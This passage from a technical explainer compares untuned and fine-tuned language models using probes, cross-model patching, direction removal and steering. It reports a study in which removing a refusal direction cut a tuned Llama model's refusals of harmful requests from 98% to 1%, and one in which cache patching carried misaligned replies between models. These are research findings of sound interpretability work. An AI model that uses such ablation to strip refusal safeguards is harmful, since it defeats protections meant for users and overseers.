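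A calculation shows why these rotations lower the old probe's AUROC so little. If the two classes form equally large, round clouds of states, their separation in standard deviations is $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the old probe separates the classes by only $\cos\theta$ times as much. If the new model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.93, the old one should reach 0.90 after a rotation of 30°, 0.77 after 60° and 0.50 after 90°. In the reasoning models, the AUROC fell even less than this predicts, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions the probe is not sensitive to.

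The probe trained on model A scores at chance on model B because it relies on a number that is always zero in B. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the direction has rotated. To check, the researcher can fit a linear map from the tuned model's states to the base model's on unlabelled text, then apply the old probe to the mapped states. If the probe works, the tuned model still encodes the property, but in a different direction. Whether this change affects the replies depends on the later layers, which may have changed to match.

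The choice of metric can also make a transfer seem to fail. A constant shift in the states raises or lowers every probe score equally, which leaves AUROC the same but can push most inputs across a fixed cut-off. Tsatsos's probes, tested at the same cut-off on a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, flagged 29% to 42% with the base models and 38% to 68% with the reasoning models.

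Nathan and colleagues could have tested the probes trained on the untuned models on the tuned ones without any new labels. If those probes had also worked there, that would have been better evidence of similar states than two equal scores from separately trained probes, but it would not have shown that either model used the directions the probes found to write its answers.

### Patching states from one model into the other

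Patching tests whether a difference in hidden states causes a difference in output. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes patching between two inputs in one model from patching between two models on the same input. A comparison of an untuned and a tuned model needs the latter:

1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and save its hidden states at one layer.
2. Run the untuned model on the same prompt up to that layer.
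3. Replace its states with the saved ones, at one token or at several.
4. Let the untuned model's remaining layers finish the calculation, and compare the output with that of both models.
5. Repeat the test in the other direction, with untuned states in the tuned model.

Suppose that after "I'm", the log-probability of "checking" minus that of "sorry" is −2 in the untuned model and 3 in the tuned one, a difference of 5 points. If patching one state in the untuned model raises its value from −2 to 2, the patch has recovered 4 of the 5 points, or 80%. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) scores whole replies in the same way, using the log-probability of a preferred reply minus that of a rejected one.

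At the very top of a decoder-only model, patching can test one version of the decoding explanation. A program runs the tuned model but passes its final hidden state, after the last normalisation, to the untuned model's output layer at every step. If the replies stay as good under the same decoding settings, the improvement comes from the hidden states. If they become as bad as the untuned model's, the improvement depends on the tuned output layer. (When tuning leaves the output layer frozen, this patch changes nothing.)

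Patching lower down can show when the difference arises. In decoder-only models, attention reads earlier tokens through cached vectors called keys and values. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged this cache between untuned and tuned versions of three models, each tuned with LoRA on 12 narrow tasks. When the untuned model used the tuned model's cache for the prompt, it mostly adopted conventions such as always replying in German. Harmful tendencies also transferred substantially. After one model was tuned on bad medical advice, 7.2% of its replies were misaligned. The untuned version gave no misaligned replies on its own, but 4.8% of its replies were misaligned when it used the tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the reply. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format generally did not transfer.

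Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, especially those in the system prompt and the fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. In a contact-center model, a house style for summaries might also be stored in the prompt's states, while better extraction of facts arises only as the model writes. A probe on the prompt could then miss the better extraction. This may apply less to Observe.AI's main runs, which tuned all the weights, because Loos and Eberle found that models relied less on the cache after full tuning or at higher learning rates.

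Laubrock used patching to find where tuning had repaired the answers about negated statements, which probes could classify almost perfectly even before tuning. In roughly the upper half of the layers, patching the states at the tokens after the statement transferred the repair. In the lower layers, the states at the statement's own tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. A probe on the statement's tokens in an upper layer would therefore have been in the wrong place to find the change.

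### How patching can mislead

A patch between models may have no effect because the receiving model's layers cannot use the inserted states. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took states from a run on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and patched them into a run on a false one about Seattle. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that the tuned models still used the base model's representations of facts but had also developed new ones. A researcher who patched only from tuned to base might have concluded that the states played no part.

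Changes in different layers may also depend on each other. Here is an invented example, with the percentage of acceptable summaries from combinations of two models' layers:

| | Untuned upper layers | Tuned upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| **Untuned lower layers** | 40 | 45 |
| **Tuned lower layers** | 50 | 85 |

Using tuned upper layers instead of untuned ones adds 5 points when the lower layers are untuned and 35 points when they are tuned. Someone who tested only the first case would attribute almost none of the 45-point improvement to the upper layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses the difference between these two gains to test whether a change in late layers depends on altered states in the layers below.

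A patch can also have a large effect for the wrong reason. *Same Targets, Different Computation* warns of inserted states that the receiving model would never compute itself and of interventions that activate pathways it doesn't normally use. When Loos and Eberle inserted the untuned model's whole cache into models tuned to parse sentences, between 17% and 41% of replies collapsed into repetition, so a loss of skill in these replies is weak evidence of where the skill was.

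Controls can separate such damage from the effect of interest. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models pass on the carried digit in a sum. It measured the effect of inserting states from a problem with the opposite carry, then subtracted the effect of inserting the other model's states for the same problem. The remaining effect should come from the carry rather than from mixing two models. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) used a negative control for the effects of token position and activation size.

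Minder and colleagues needed a control of this kind when they replaced only one component of the state. They took the tuned model's states and exchanged the part along $\bar\delta$ for the untuned model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{untuned}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the tuning documents, so the vector was useful there. On ordinary web text, it made two of the models better, as expected if the vector came from overfitting. It made the third, Gemma 3 1B, slightly worse, but so did replacing the component along control directions, because Gemma's states had moved so far during tuning that almost any replacement disrupted the model. The control directions were differences between pairs of the model's own states. Random directions may have no effect on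 the output, which would make any other direction look important by comparison.

### Removing a probed direction

Removal tests whether a model relies on a direction that a probe has found. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length 1, the program replaces each hidden state with

$$\tilde h = h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h.$$

Removing the direction $(1,0)$ from the state $(3,4)$ gives $(0,4)$. The model then generates its reply from the changed states. Suppose a probe on the tuned contact-center model distinguishes summary sentences that the call supports from ones it doesn't. If removing the probe's direction makes unsupported sentences more common, the model probably relied on something along that direction. If removal cuts the share of acceptable summaries from 85% to the untuned model's 40%, the direction may account for the whole improvement, or removing it may have damaged the model.

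Removing a direction can damage the model because zero may be an abnormal value for the component along it. If that component is usually 9 for unsupported sentences and 11 for supported ones, removal sets both to 0, far outside the normal range. Setting both to 10 instead erases the distinction with much less disruption. Removing control directions and checking that summaries remain fluent also help to detect general damage.

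If removing a property's direction leaves the reply unchanged, the model may still use the property, because its states could contain the same information along another direction that later layers can read. Training a new probe on the states after removal shows whether the property is still linearly readable. An unchanged reply suggests that the reply does not depend on the property only if the new probe cannot read it, and even then the information could remain in a nonlinear form.

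### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states instead of removing it:

$$\tilde h = h + \lambda r,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. It tests whether more of this component is enough to change the output. If adding the tuned model's direction for supported sentences made the untuned model write better summaries, the untuned layers would already be able to use such a signal, and tuning might mainly have strengthened it.

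Du and colleagues used steering and removal to test whether directions keep their function after tuning. They found the truth direction by subtracting the average state for false statements from the average for true ones. In Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the base model's truth direction changed the answers about as well as the Instruct model's own. On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete reversal, the effect was 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction and 0.62 to 0.88 with the Instruct model's.

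The direction for refusing requests gave a different result. The team removed it for 100 harmful requests and added it for 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests refused by two models tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, one with supervised tuning only and one with the full process.

| Tuned model | Direction taken from | Harmful requests, after removal | Harmless requests, after adding |
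|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | no change | 99 | 1 |
| | its own states | 79 | 100 |
| | base model | 99 | 85 |
| Full process | no change | 98 | 0 |
| | its own states | 1 | 100 |
| | base model | 95 | 8 |

In the fully tuned model, the model's own direction controls refusal almost completely, while the base model's direction has little effect. A probe for harmful requests can transfer well between base and tuned models, as Tsatsos found, even if the direction for refusing them changes. Recognising a harmful request is different from refusing it, and tuning was more likely to change how models refuse.

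The supervised model shows why steering alone can mislead. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction left its refusals of harmful ones at 99%, so the direction could trigger refusals without being necessary for them. Adding the supervised model's own direction triggered refusal every time, but removing it prevented only about a fifth of the usual refusals. Du and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a reply, so incoherent text would have counted as compliance.

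A strong push can also produce text that the model would rarely write otherwise, like the stock tips in place of a joke. The same push can have opposite effects in different conversations, as it did in Gemma after the discussion of chakras. A test on contact-center models should therefore try several strengths, use calls that were not used to find the direction, and have annotators rate whole summaries without knowing which came from a steered model.
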